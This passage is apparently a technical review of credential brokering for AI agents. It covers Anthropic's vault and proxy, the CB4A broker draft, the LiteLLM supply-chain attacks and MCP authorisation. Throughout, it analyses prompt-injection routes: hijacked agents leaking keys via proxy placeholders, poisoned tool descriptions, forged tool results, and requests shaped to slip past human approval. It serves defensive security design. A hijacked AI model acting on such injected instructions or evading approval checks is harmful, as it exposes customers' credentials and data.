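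Anthropic judged that giving each token a narrower scope, the obvious fix, was insufficient because it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and such assumptions go out of date as models improve. This is a good argument for moving the token out of the sandbox, but a weaker one against narrowing its scope. A chat token limited to one channel can't post in another, however capable the model is. Scope matters just as much after the move, since a hijacked agent can still ask for the token to be used.

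The current design has three components:

- The harness is the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls, so it does the orchestrator's job. It keeps no state of its own.
- The sandbox is the container where Claude's code runs. The harness calls it like any other tool, by sending a name and an input and receiving a string.
- The session is an append-only log of events, stored outside both.

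Reliability and speed were important motives for separating the harness from the sandbox. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call and Claude can request a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, another harness reads the log and continues. Claude also no longer waits for a container before starting work, which cut the median wait for the first token by roughly 60%.

The split also protects the record of what happened. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a third-party review done from inside the sandbox, concludes that a compromised sandbox can't tamper with the log or influence the harness. The claim about the harness is too strong, because the harness passes the sandbox's output to Claude, and that output can contain a prompt injection.

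### The vault and its proxy

If the weekly agent posts its summary through an MCP server for the chat service, the credential takes this route:

1. The customer stores the chat token in a vault, together with the web address of the MCP server it is for. Anthropic's interface never returns the secret.
2. The customer's application starts Friday's session and names the vault.
3. Claude proposes the post. The call goes to a dedicated proxy with a token that identifies the session.
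4. The proxy finds the credential that matches the server's address, attaches it and makes the call.
5. The result returns to Claude, and the harness records it in the session log.

The vault and the proxy together act as the broker. Neither the harness nor the sandbox ever receives the chat token. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the vault encrypts its contents and releases a credential only in response to a signed request.

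The chat token is still a standing credential, but the agent can no longer reach it. If the customer replaces or deletes the token, running sessions pick up the change without a restart, as Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains. There may be a short delay because the service checks for changes periodically.

### Where the Git token sits

The service handles Git repositories differently, and Anthropic's April account of this is ambiguous. When a sandbox starts, the service uses the repository's access token to clone the files, then "wires" the token into the local Git remote, the stored address to which Git sends changes. The agent can push and pull without handling the token itself.

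A common way to give Git a token is to write it into the remote's address, which Git keeps in a plain text file. If Anthropic did that, any code in the sandbox could read the token with one command, and the design would fail to keep credentials out of the sandbox. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki, describes the tokens as embedded in the local remote but also concludes that sandbox code can't access credentials. These statements can't both be true if the remote contains the actual token.

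Later material describes a safer arrangement. *Managed Agents*, an undated reference file that appears to be a repackaged copy of Anthropic's developer guidance, states that the token never enters the container. Git commands go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's June post also places GitHub tokens in a separate vault behind a proxy. The April wording would fit this arrangement if "wiring" meant pointing the Git remote at the proxy.

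Anthropic's current guide, *Accessing GitHub*, explains that the token is used for cloning and pushing, that the interface doesn't return it, and that the customer can replace it during a session. The guide doesn't specify where the token is stored.

The token is therefore probably outside the sandbox and unreadable from inside it. The evidence for this is Anthropic's June post and a second-hand file, since Pluto Security doesn't report inspecting an attached repository. A customer could check by attaching a test repository with a disposable token and searching the sandbox for that token.

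### Keys that the sandbox can use but not read

Many command-line tools read their key from an environment variable, and at first the service couldn't support them safely. *Managed Agents* lists tools for services such as AWS and Stripe as not yet supported. Anthropic has since added a method that puts a placeholder in the variable. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. This fails for tools that use the key to compute a signature, because they sign with the placeholder.

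The stored key is initially kept out of the sandbox, but secrets can still leak in several ways. For example, Anthropic warns that if a program exchanges its key for a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. Customers should make that exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

The list of permitted destinations matters even more. A customer can limit a key to named hosts or leave it unrestricted. Anthropic notes that only the sandbox's network policy limits where an unrestricted key can go. If that policy is unrestricted too, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key, even though no code in the sandbox had read that key.

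Limiting the hosts may not be enough either. By default, the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies as well as headers. The documented rules suggest that an agent could save the placeholder in a page on a permitted service, then read the page back with the real key in it. None of the published reviews demonstrates this attack. Restricting replacement to headers would prevent it.

Pluto Security also found a real token in the sandbox's environment variables. The token authorises outbound traffic and lists the organisation's identifier and every permitted host. Any process in the sandbox can read it, so an attacker can learn where data could be sent. When Pluto Security tried the token from another container, the proxy rejected it.

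So the stated aim holds for MCP credentials in the vault and probably for Git tokens. Whether it holds for environment variables depends on the customer's settings.

### What a hijacked session can do

The proxy attaches the stored chat token instead of creating a narrower one for the task, so a hijacked session can do everything the token permits. hi120ki points out that if a Slack token permits both reading channels and writing messages, the vault can't restrict it to reading. The customer has to choose a narrow scope when first obtaining the token.

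Human approval may stop some misuse. Pluto Security found that calls to MCP tools wait for approval by default, so an agent couldn't post a false summary until somebody approved the call. A team that wants its weekly post to go out unattended will probably turn this requirement off. The built-in tools, including the command line that the agent uses for Git, run without approval by default, so a hijacked coding agent could push a backdoor to its repository straight away. Unlike GitHub Agentic Workflows, the service doesn't hold such writes for a separate check.

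Sub-agents get little protection from one another. When a session has several agents, they all share the vault's credentials, and each agent can use a credential if its own definition includes the matching MCP server. In the weekly job, leaving the chat server out of the reader's definition would keep the reader from posting, but two agents that both use the server have the same authority on it.

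The vault also makes a confused deputy attack possible. Anyone with a workspace's API key can use any credential stored in that workspace. hi120ki gives the example of Bob, who starts a session and names Alice's vault instead of his own. The agent then reads and edits Alice's Notion pages on Bob's instructions. This requires neither prompt injection nor a fault in the proxy.

hi120ki's remedy is a separate sign-in page that identifies each user and selects only that user's vault. This makes the customer's application part of the trusted computing base. The API key needs strong protection too, because Pluto Security found that one key opens every agent, session and event log in a workspace.

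### The default network setting

Network limits determine where a hijacked session can send the data it has read. Pluto Security tried to bypass the outbound proxy by removing its settings, connecting directly to public addresses and contacting the cloud provider's internal metadata service, but every attempt failed. However, in April 2026 the default policy let the proxy forward traffic to almost any host on the internet.

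Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* still gives unrestricted networking as the default for environments created through the API, while sandboxes set up through Claude Studio start with limited networking. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* now recommends limited networking, uses it in the first example and explains the risks of unrestricted networking. An older copy of the same guide opened with an unrestricted example.

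Limited networking blocks every host that the customer hasn't allowed, except those needed for attached repositories. Pluto Security found that the April version also allowed six Anthropic-related hosts that the customer hadn't listed, including an error-reporting service. Allowing package managers creates a larger gap because it also permits access to GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. An attacker with an account on any of these could inject an instruction containing their own token and have the agent upload files there.

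### Who must be trusted

The harness must pass on the calls Claude proposed and record them accurately. If an attacker took it over, they could misuse the tools of the sessions it runs, but they wouldn't obtain the stored credentials. The proxy handles the real credentials, so an error in matching addresses could send a token to the wrong server. The vault has the largest blast radius because it holds credentials for many customers.

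Anthropic operates all of these and supplies the model. Pluto Security also found that the outbound proxy decrypts and re-encrypts the sandbox's traffic, which lets Anthropic inspect requests. The design protects a customer's keys from a hijacked agent, but not from a compromised or dishonest provider. The session log does not protect against a customer's own administrators, who can permanently delete a session and its history through the interface.

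### Moving the sandbox into the customer's network

In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced two ways to move some of these boundaries. A self-hosted sandbox runs the agent's code on the customer's infrastructure. An MCP tunnel lets an agent in Anthropic's cloud reach a tool server inside the customer's private network.

| Function | Anthropic's sandbox | Self-hosted sandbox |
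|---|---|---|
| Harness and session log | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Isolation of running code | Anthropic | customer |
| Outbound network limits | Anthropic enforces the customer's settings | customer's own firewall |
| Replacing placeholders with keys | Anthropic's proxy | a proxy the customer must run |
| Attached Git repositories | supported | not supported |

With self-hosting, a program called a worker collects tool calls from a queue at Anthropic, runs them locally and sends back the results. Files can stay on the customer's machines, but anything a tool returns goes to Anthropic so that Claude can read it. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the service rejects attached GitHub repositories in this mode. The customer has to arrange Git access another way, and leaving a token in the sandbox would again give the code running there access to a credential.

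The worker needs its own key, which Anthropic's quickstart places in an environment variable on the machine that runs the agent's tools. This is uncomfortably close to the old single-container design. The key is less powerful than a general API key because it only gives access to one environment's queue and lets its holder submit results to sessions, but a thief could still use it to send Claude false results. Anthropic's *Security model* advises customers to keep the key in a secrets manager and to use separate environments for users who don't trust one another. It also warns that Anthropic can't detect when the key has been stolen, although revoking it takes effect on the worker's next request.

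A tunnel doesn't change where the sandbox runs, and customers can use one with either kind of sandbox. The customer installs a small gateway that makes an outbound connection to Anthropic, so the firewall doesn't have to accept inbound traffic. This keeps the tool server off the public internet, but a hijacked session can still send it any call that the session's tools and credentials allow. If the server fronts an internal database, those calls can reach the database. Tunnels are still in a limited research preview.

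## Credential Broker for Agents: a broker's trust boundaries and threats

Anthropic's vault proxy attaches the chat token after a call has left the agent, so the agent never holds the token. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), the broker gives the agent a real token for most services, but the token expires within seconds or minutes. Hartman also works out what an attacker would gain at each boundary inside the broker, whereas many designs assume that nobody has compromised the broker.

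CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted it as an individual on 29 March 2026. It expired on 30 September 2026, and there appears to be no revised version. Hartman reports no implementation, tests or measurements of CB4A, so readers can judge it only as a design. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) covers related ground but is a separate individual draft.

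### Separating the decision from the delivery

The broker has two main parts. The policy decision point checks the agent's request against the policy and signs an approval or refusal. It has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point fetches a long-lived key from a vault and uses it to mint a short-lived token. It does this only when it receives a signed approval, and it makes no policy decisions.

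The decision point is more exposed because it reads requests that a hijacked agent may have written. One threat Hartman describes is a crafted request that exploits the policy engine, and the draft requires the engine to convert every field to a fixed type before evaluating it. If the attack succeeds anyway, the attacker can't steal keys from the decision point because it holds none.

An attacker may not need to compromise both the decision point and the delivery point, although Hartman is right that compromising one does not yield the other. Someone who controls the decision point can approve any request from an agent they have also hijacked, and the delivery point will mint the token. They can then post to company announcements without ever seeing the chat workspace's long-lived key. Someone who controls the delivery point can skip the approval and request keys from the vault. The split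 would be stronger if the vault also required a signed approval before releasing a key. Hartman instead relies on the access rules of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that protects the vault.

The design also allows two people acting together to bypass the decision point in an emergency, for 30 minutes by default. The delivery point must therefore accept some authorisation other than a signed decision, but Hartman doesn't describe it.

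### What an attacker gains at each boundary

Before an agent can request a token, it needs a workload identity. CB4A uses SPIRE, an implementation of the SPIFFE standard. A SPIRE service on the agent's machine checks the machine and the process, then issues an identity document that lasts one hour by default. Hartman's five trust boundaries start at this step. Each row of the table assumes that an attacker has taken over the first component named. The last column extends the draft's analysis of the consequences by one step.

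| Boundary | What the attacker gains, according to Hartman | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and SPIRE service | the agent's identity until it expires | requests for anything the policy allows that agent |
| SPIRE service and decision point | the ability to submit requests, but not to approve them | tokens for any request that qualifies for automatic approval |
| Decision point and delivery point | approval decisions, but no credentials | freshly minted tokens for whatever the attacker approves |
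| Delivery point and vault | active credentials, within the vault's access rules | every key that those rules let the delivery point fetch |
| Decision point and approval service | automatic approvals only, since riskier requests still need a person | risky requests falsely marked as automatic |

The last row depends on whether the delivery point checks human approvers' signatures. Hartman wants approvers to sign their responses, but the draft doesn't require this check. If the delivery point checks only the decision point's signature, a compromised decision point can bypass human approval.

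The identity check is less useful against prompt injection than against an impostor. An injected instruction changes what the model does but not which process is running, so a hijacked agent still passes the check.

Hartman's claim that the trust model is identical on a single laptop and across a data centre is hard to accept, because the home version runs every component on the agent's own machine and merges the delivery point with access to the vault. An agent with a command line under the user's account might be able to read the broker's files or memory. Hartman lists shared development machines without container isolation among the remaining risks.

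### From a signed request to a 60-second token

Hartman's worked example is very close to the weekly post. An agent wants to post a stand-up summary to the #engineering channel on Slack:

1. The agent fills in a "task request envelope". It gives the service, the action, the channel, the scope "channels:write", a reason and a lifetime of 60 seconds. The agent signs the envelope with its workload identity.
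2. The decision point checks the identity, compares the service, action and scope with the policy, and compares the request with the agent's past behaviour. A routine post would probably qualify for automatic approval, which Hartman expects to take less than 10 milliseconds.
3. The delivery point receives the signed approval, fetches the long-lived Slack key, mints the token and erases the key from its memory.
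4. The agent calls Slack directly with the token.
5. After 60 seconds the token stops working. The agent cannot renew it and must make a new request.

The broker records the chain in a log that neither of its two main parts can edit. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no tokens.

Slack is an awkward example because it isn't one of the platforms (AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub) for which Hartman explains how to mint a short-lived token. There is also a generic method for services that support OAuth token exchange. If a service supports none of these methods, the broker has to fall back on a proxy.

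The policy check also comes before the call, so the broker approves what the agent says it will do. The envelope names #engineering, but the scope "channels:write" doesn't name a channel. Unless the service can issue a token for a single channel, an agent that asked to post to #engineering could use its 60 seconds to post to company announcements. Hartman acknowledges that the service's token system determines how narrow a token can be. A proxy, by contrast, would receive the actual message and its destination, and could refuse to forward it.

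### Proxying, minting and lending

The draft describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access:

| | Proxying | Minting | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | no credential for the service | a short-lived token | the long-lived key |
| Path of each call | through the broker | straight to the service | straight to the service |
| Services it works with | any | those that issue short-lived tokens | any |
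| If the credential leaks from the agent | nothing usable at the service | access until the token expires | full access until somebody revokes the key |
| Hartman's recommendation | fallback | first choice | last resort |

Proxying isolates the credential best, but it adds a network hop to every call, and the proxy must understand the request format of every service it covers. Minting avoids both drawbacks. Lending is for old services that support no other method. The broker hands over the real key and schedules its revocation, and if the revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely.

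Hartman calls the proxy a single point of failure but doesn't apply that label to minting, which has a similar weakness. The broker refuses to issue tokens whenever the decision point, the delivery point, the vault or the log is down. With 60-second tokens, agents would lose access within about a minute of an outage. Refusing is the safe choice, but it lets an attacker who can disable the log stop every agent. The draft's threats don't include denial of service.

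Several companies have chosen the proxy as their main design. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among those that attach credentials outside the agent. In a discussion of CB4A, agentgateway (2026), a project that builds such a gateway, argues that other measures only limit the damage from a leaked credential, while a proxy leaves the agent with no credential to leak. Both Infisical and agentgateway have a commercial or technical interest in the approach, but the argument is right about leaks. The drawback is that every call passes through a component with access to everyone's keys.

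### Tying a token to its holder

A minted token sits in the agent's memory, where an attacker might copy it. CB4A therefore uses Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a 2023 internet standard for sender-constrained tokens. The agent creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the delivery point, which binds the token to that key. For each call, the agent signs a fresh proof with the private key. The service checks the token and the proof together, so an attacker who finds only the token in a log can't use it.

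The protection fails if the thief also copies the private key, as it does with Dantuluri and Sundi's tokens. Hartman lists this as the remaining risk. The protection also doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent, because the agent will sign the attacker's request itself.

DPoP also requires the service to check proofs. If a service can't, Hartman's design routes the call through a proxy that checks the proof and then attaches the real credential. Minting in its intended form therefore works only with services that both issue short-lived tokens and check DPoP proofs. The draft describes Azure's short-lived tokens as bearer tokens. On a strict reading, calls with such tokens would have to go through the proxy, and this fallback could become the usual arrangement.

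The draft's security section makes DPoP compulsory, but the minimum version of CB4A leaves it out. A company that deployed only the minimum version would issue tokens that a thief could replay until they expired.

### How much a short lifetime helps

A 90-day key is valid for 129,600 times as long as a 60-second token. A thief who copies the token has at most a minute to use it, and usually less, which rules out selling it or saving it for later. The improvement is large, but the damage doesn't shrink by the same factor, because a program can send many requests in a minute.

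Short lifetimes limit a thief far more than they limit a persistent hijacker, because a hijacked agent can request another token whenever one expires. If its requests keep passing automatic approval, it can draw 24 × 60 = 1,440 consecutive tokens a day, and after 90 days it will have had access for as long as the old key would have allowed. Its identity document expires every hour, but it also passes the 24 identity checks a day because the agent's process is still genuine.

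Comparing requests with past behaviour may catch some of this. The weekly agent normally needs one posting token every Friday, so 1,440 a day would stand out. But a customer support agent might legitimately need hundreds a day, and a patient attacker could stay close to its normal rate. The minimum version of CB4A relies on fixed rules instead, so the hijacked agent keeps its access until somebody notices or the agent restarts without the malicious text.

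### The eleven threats

The draft's abstract promises ten threats, but its appendix lists eleven:

| Component | Threat | Remaining risk, according to Hartman |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and its tokens | theft and replay of a token | the thief also takes the private key |
| Agent and its tokens | combining the tokens of several hijacked agents | detection needs a learning period |
| Agent and its tokens | bypassing the broker | machines with broad network access and weak isolation |
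| Request envelope | a manipulative justification | none, if implementers follow the specification |
| Decision point | a crafted request that exploits the policy engine | low, if implemented correctly |
| Approval service | evading human approval or wearing approvers down | human factors have no complete technical fix |
| Approval service | impersonating an approver | physical theft of the approver's security key |
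| Delivery point | compromise of the component | the long-lived key is briefly in memory |
| Delivery point | revocation that reaches a service too late | a delay at services that cache earlier decisions |
| Log | altered or missing entries | an attacker controls both the broker and the log |
| Whole broker | staff under pressure create ways round the checks | a matter of governance |

Only compromise of the delivery point is rated "critical". Hartman describes the remaining risk as the short period in which a key is in memory while the broker mints a token. This is accurate for an attacker who reads the memory only once, but an attacker who can run code in the delivery point can fetch one key after another, without waiting for an agent's request, for as long as the vault allows it. Restricting the delivery point's outbound network access, as Hartman recommends, would make those keys harder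 to send out.

The defence against late revocation is also incomplete. Hartman refers to three configurable revocation strategies but never describes them. In practice, CB4A would rely on tokens expiring quickly.

In the weekly job, a hijacked reader with a token for the tickets and a hijacked poster with one for the channel can combine their access to publish a confidential ticket, even though each request was reasonable by itself. Hartman recommends looking for suspicious patterns across agents, but only the most advanced version of CB4A includes this.

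"Credential Broker for Agents" does not list misuse within an approved scope, such as posting a false summary in the right channel, as a separate threat. But Hartman recommends monitoring how agents use their tokens, and acknowledges that even a short-lived token can be used to do significant damage.

### Calling services directly, and blocking direct calls

The minting model is fast because the agent calls the service directly. But to stop agents from bypassing the broker, Hartman recommends firewall rules that block direct traffic from agents to those services, or address lookups that send agents to the broker's proxy. A company that strictly followed either recommendation would end up with proxying.

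Hartman's reason for blocking is sound and comes from cloud access security brokers, products that companies place between their staff and cloud services. Experience with these products showed that having the network force traffic through a broker is safer than relying on each client to send it there. If the network does not enforce this, a hijacked agent could use an old key left in a configuration file or another program's memory to get access with no approval, narrowing or expiry.

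One of the draft's bypass scenarios shows how far the two parts conflict. An agent obtains a token legitimately and, before it expires, uses it to call the service directly, outside the audit trail. The minting model normally works the same way. The broker can log that it issued a token for posting to Slack, but the agent's posts don't pass through it, so only Slack's log shows what the agent wrote and how often it posted. Hartman does recommend comparing service logs with the broker's records, which would reveal the use of an old key after the event.

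A third recommendation comes closest to resolving the conflict. A small proxy beside each agent intercepts outgoing traffic and allows only requests that carry a token from the broker. The agent can then call Slack with its minted token but not with an old key, and the proxy never needs the workspace's long-lived key. But the proxy has to recognise valid tokens from many services, and it adds a component to the path of every call. Alternatively, the resource itself can refuse all other callers, as in the Sovereign Execution Broker.

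Hartman says that network enforcement "MUST" prevent bypass, but elsewhere says only that deployments "SHOULD" use it. None of the draft's three capability levels includes it, so a company could meet every requirement of the highest level and still leave open a route to the service that bypasses the broker.

### What the human approver reads

The envelope includes a text field in which the agent explains its request. The decision point must ignore this text because a hijacked agent could write anything there. Hartman says the field is only for investigating incidents, and so claims that manipulative explanations pose no remaining risk if implementers follow the specification.

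Moderate-risk requests, however, go to a person, and the draft includes the justification in what that person sees. If a poisoned ticket makes the agent ask to post to company announcements, the agent might explain that the team lead wants a wider audience. The approver may have no quick way to check this. Hartman's claim is therefore reasonable only for automatic decisions.

Showing the approver the user's original instruction would be safer. The envelope contains a reference to it, but the agent fills in that field too and could point to a different instruction, so a trusted component outside the agent would have to link the request to the original instruction. The approver could then compare "summarise this week's tickets and post the result" with a request to write to the whole company.

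Hartman would counter approval fatigue, the habit of clicking OK without reading, by limiting how many requests an agent can send and forcing a pause after a run of approvals. The broker would also sometimes present a harmless request as suspicious, to test whether the approver is paying attention. Hartman accepts that these measures can't remove the problem. Sending each request to the agent's owner may help more, since the owner knows what the agent is for. After hours, the request could go to whoever is on call. If nobody answers within five minutes, the broker refuses the request by default.

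To approve the riskiest requests, the approver must sign in with a phishing-resistant security key. This makes the approver much harder to impersonate, but it can't show that they understood the request. A hijacked agent may also try to avoid human review by shaping each request to qualify for automatic approval.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Hartman's main evidence that agents need a broker is a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, open-source software that SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a unified gateway to more than 100 model providers. A company that runs the gateway gives it the keys for the providers the company uses, and the company's applications call the gateway. LiteLLM thus already did much of what a proxying broker does.

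Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. On 19 March, attackers made Trivy's build component point to a malicious release. Five days later, LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, and the malicious code copied a token for publishing to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software. Someone then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

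According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched machines for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to a server outside the project's control. The publishing token was itself a standing credential. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that a thief can use a long-lived PyPI token well after stealing it, even if nobody has detected the theft.

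In their primary reports, LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes and PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the repository and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but an automated build system can download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of victims.

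Hartman gives much larger figures of more than 300 gigabytes of stolen credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Neither PyPI's report nor LiteLLM's update contains these figures. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports a later estimate by CloudSEK, a security company, that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines were potentially exposed. CloudSEK stressed that exposure doesn't prove compromise. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* adds that the figures are a reconstruction and need independent verification. The number of pipelines is more than three times PyPI's number of downloads, so either single downloads reached several pipelines or the two organisations counted different things. The attack was clearly large, but there is no reliable public figure for how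 many credentials the attackers took.

### Whether a broker reduces or concentrates the risk

NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* argues that LiteLLM's role as a credential proxy made the attack especially severe, because one compromise could expose a company's keys for every model provider. That fairly describes a gateway installed from PyPI during the attack, but LiteLLM reports that its official container image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. The malware also took keys from machines that used LiteLLM only as a library. The attack therefore illustrates both the danger of leaving keys on many machines, which a broker reduces, and the danger of collecting them in one place, which a broker increases.

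A broker lowers the expected loss if it is harder to compromise than the average team, but it makes the worst year much worse because a complete compromise exposes every key. Suppose forty teams each keep their own chat key, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. The company can expect to lose two keys a year, but if the thefts are independent, it will almost certainly never lose all forty in the same year. If a broker instead holds all forty keys and has a 1% chance of complete compromise each year, the expected loss falls to 0.4 keys a year, but the company has a 1% chance each year of losing all forty at once.

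The March attack weakens the assumption that thefts are independent. Forty agents at one company probably share many packages, so one malicious release could steal all forty keys even if there were no broker. Concentrating the keys in a broker therefore seems less like a new danger. One small service is also easier to protect than forty machines that run code written by a model.

CB4A would probably have helped a machine that installed the malicious package. If the agent held only a 60-second token, that token would have been of little use by the time the attackers sorted through the stolen data. Ordinary keys, by contrast, can stay valid for weeks or months after a company removes the package, according to CloudSEK researchers cited by ITPro. CB4A would not have protected any other keys on the machine, such as a developer's own SSH key.

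If the malicious package had reached the delivery point, the result would have depended on how strictly the company had followed the design. LiteLLM's gateway needs provider keys for routine work, whereas CB4A's delivery point fetches a key from the vault, mints a token and erases the key. CB4A's approach leaves less to steal at any moment, though malware that stays in place can keep collecting keys.

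A gateway can also leak credentials without an attacker. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a bug from March, separate from the attack, that could copy request headers, including API keys in plain text, into logs and monitoring systems. CB4A's log entry format records a credential's scope and lifetime but sensibly has no field for the credential itself.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time on 21 October 2026. This time, according to its developers, the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and its container registries. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub command-line tokens to push and approve the malicious packages.

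After the March attack, LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for replacing long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. That was a good response to a stolen publishing token, but it offers little protection when an attacker can make the genuine pipeline publish. Short-lived tokens similarly offer little protection against a hijacked agent that can keep requesting new 60-second tokens. The approval step also failed, because stolen tokens were enough to approve the release. A broker that let approvers respond with an ordinary token would have the same weakness, which supports Hartman's demand for a security key at the highest level of risk.

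Hartman names a supply chain attack as one way to compromise the delivery point, but none of the draft's controls covers the packages a company builds that component from. PyPI recommends fixing the exact version and checksum of every dependency, and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Such a wait would have kept the March versions out of a broker, since PyPI quarantined them within hours. It would also have kept out the October release, which LiteLLM withdrew the day it appeared. A delay can also hold back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that identifies updates that shouldn't wait.

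## Model Context Protocol servers: how far an adapter can be trusted

A company can vet every package in its broker and still connect its agents to adapters that strangers wrote. Many of these adapters are MCP servers. In the weekly post, the chat service's MCP server does four things:

1. It sends a list of tools to the client, the program that connects the agent to MCP servers. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of arguments, and the client puts all of this in the model's input.
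2. It receives the arguments that the agent chose, here a channel and a message.
3. It builds the web request that the chat service expects, attaches a credential and sends it.
4. It returns text, such as "message posted", which joins the model's context and can influence the next call.

A malicious server can therefore misuse the resource in step 3, by changing the message, posting elsewhere or copying what it sends, and mislead the agent in steps 1 and 4. A kernel that checks the agent's call before step 2 cannot inspect the request that reaches the chat service or verify the reply.

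### Misleading the agent

A tool description can carry instructions as easily as a ticket can. Suppose the ticket server changes the description of its search tool, adding an instruction to read the team lead's private messages first and include them in the search. The model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together, so the ticket server can influence how the agent uses the chat tools without holding a chat credential. Removing standing credentials from the agent doesn't affect this attack, but a narrow grant can block it, because the kernel will refuse the agent's request to read private messages if the weekly job has no permission for them.

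Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare such a server to a malicious device driver. They tested whether three coding agents believe false results, but didn't measure how often a model obeys a poisoned description. The tasks were a certificate renewal and a ban on deploying software before a certain date. A forged date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock, but when a tool returned a forged time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. An agent without a command line would have no clock to check, so a malicious server could probably convince the weekly agent that it was already Friday.

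### A token for one server

*Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, sets rules for servers that clients reach over the web. Supporting authorisation is optional, but if a server supports it, the client obtains a token from an authorisation server and sends it with every request.

One danger is a malicious server that seems genuine. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives the example of someone who searches for a server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that looks legitimate. Each MCP server specifies which authorisation server the client should use, so the fake one could specify the authorisation server of a genuine travel service. The user would sign in on a genuine page, and the client would send the resulting token to the fake server, which could then use it to access the genuine service.

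Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0 (RFC 8707) prevents this attack. The client must state the address of the MCP server it will use in both its authorisation request and its token request. The authorisation server then restricts the token to that address, known as the token's "audience". In the travel example, the token would name the fake server, so the genuine service would refuse it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that tokens can be bound to a particular MCP server only if the authorisation server supports it, though clients must send the MCP server's address regardless. An MCP server must reject any token it can't confirm was meant for it, but a carelessly written one might accept a token with no audience.

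MCP's tokens are still bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it at the same server until it expires.

The rules on scope work against attenuation. When a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the server should refuse it and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that this prevents a client from losing permissions it still needs. But an agent that runs weekly and once had to delete a duplicate post could keep requesting permission to delete long after it stopped needing it.

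### Forwarding the caller's token

An MCP server that receives a token might pass it on to the chat service. The specification forbids this. The table shows how one post is handled by a server that passes the token on and by one that doesn't.

| Stage | With the forwarding error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The client obtains a token | for the chat service | for the MCP server |
| The MCP server checks it | without confirming the audience | and confirms that it names this server |
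| The MCP server calls the chat service | with the same token | with a second token, issued for the chat service |
| The chat service's log shows | the client, although the MCP server sent the request | the MCP server |
| A thief copies the client's token | and posts straight to the chat service | and can use it only at the MCP server |

The error also lets the client bypass the MCP server. If the server allowed one post an hour, a hijacked agent that could reach the client's token could use it directly with the chat service and avoid that limit. The chat service may also wrongly treat the token as already validated by the MCP server.

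The correct version puts more authority in the adapter, since the second token belongs to the MCP server. The specification requires a separate token, but not one as narrow as the caller's. If the server uses one workspace-wide token for all callers, it is in the position of Hardy's compiler and must check whether this caller may post to this channel. MCP's security guidance lists relying on token scopes without this check as a common mistake.

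### A proxying server as a confused deputy

The guidance also describes a confused deputy attack that needs no prompt injection. The MCP server must identify itself to the chat service with one fixed ID, allow new clients to register themselves, and forward sign-ins without first asking the user to approve each client. The attack then works like this:

1. The team lead signs in to the chat service through the MCP server and approves access. The chat service's authorisation server leaves a cookie in the browser that records consent for the MCP server's ID.
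2. An attacker registers a client with the MCP server and gives an address under the attacker's control as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends the team lead a link that starts a sign-in for this new client.
4. The team lead clicks. The authorisation server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The MCP server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the chat service as the team lead.

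The MCP server can prevent this attack by asking for consent separately for each client, showing the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the result. Audience restriction doesn't help, because the attacker's token correctly names the MCP server. Keeping credentials away from the weekly agent doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't involve the agent. The July revision deprecates the type of registration the attack exploits, but servers that still support it remain exposed.

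The same revision also removes sessions from MCP, which creates another opportunity for confusion. A server that needs to remember something between requests now gives the client a handle, such as a workflow number, and the agent sends it back as an ordinary argument. If the server accepted a handle from anyone, the handle would become a bearer credential that an injected instruction could extract from the model's context. Under the guidance, servers therefore must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should bind each handle to the user named in the verified token.

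### Remote and local servers

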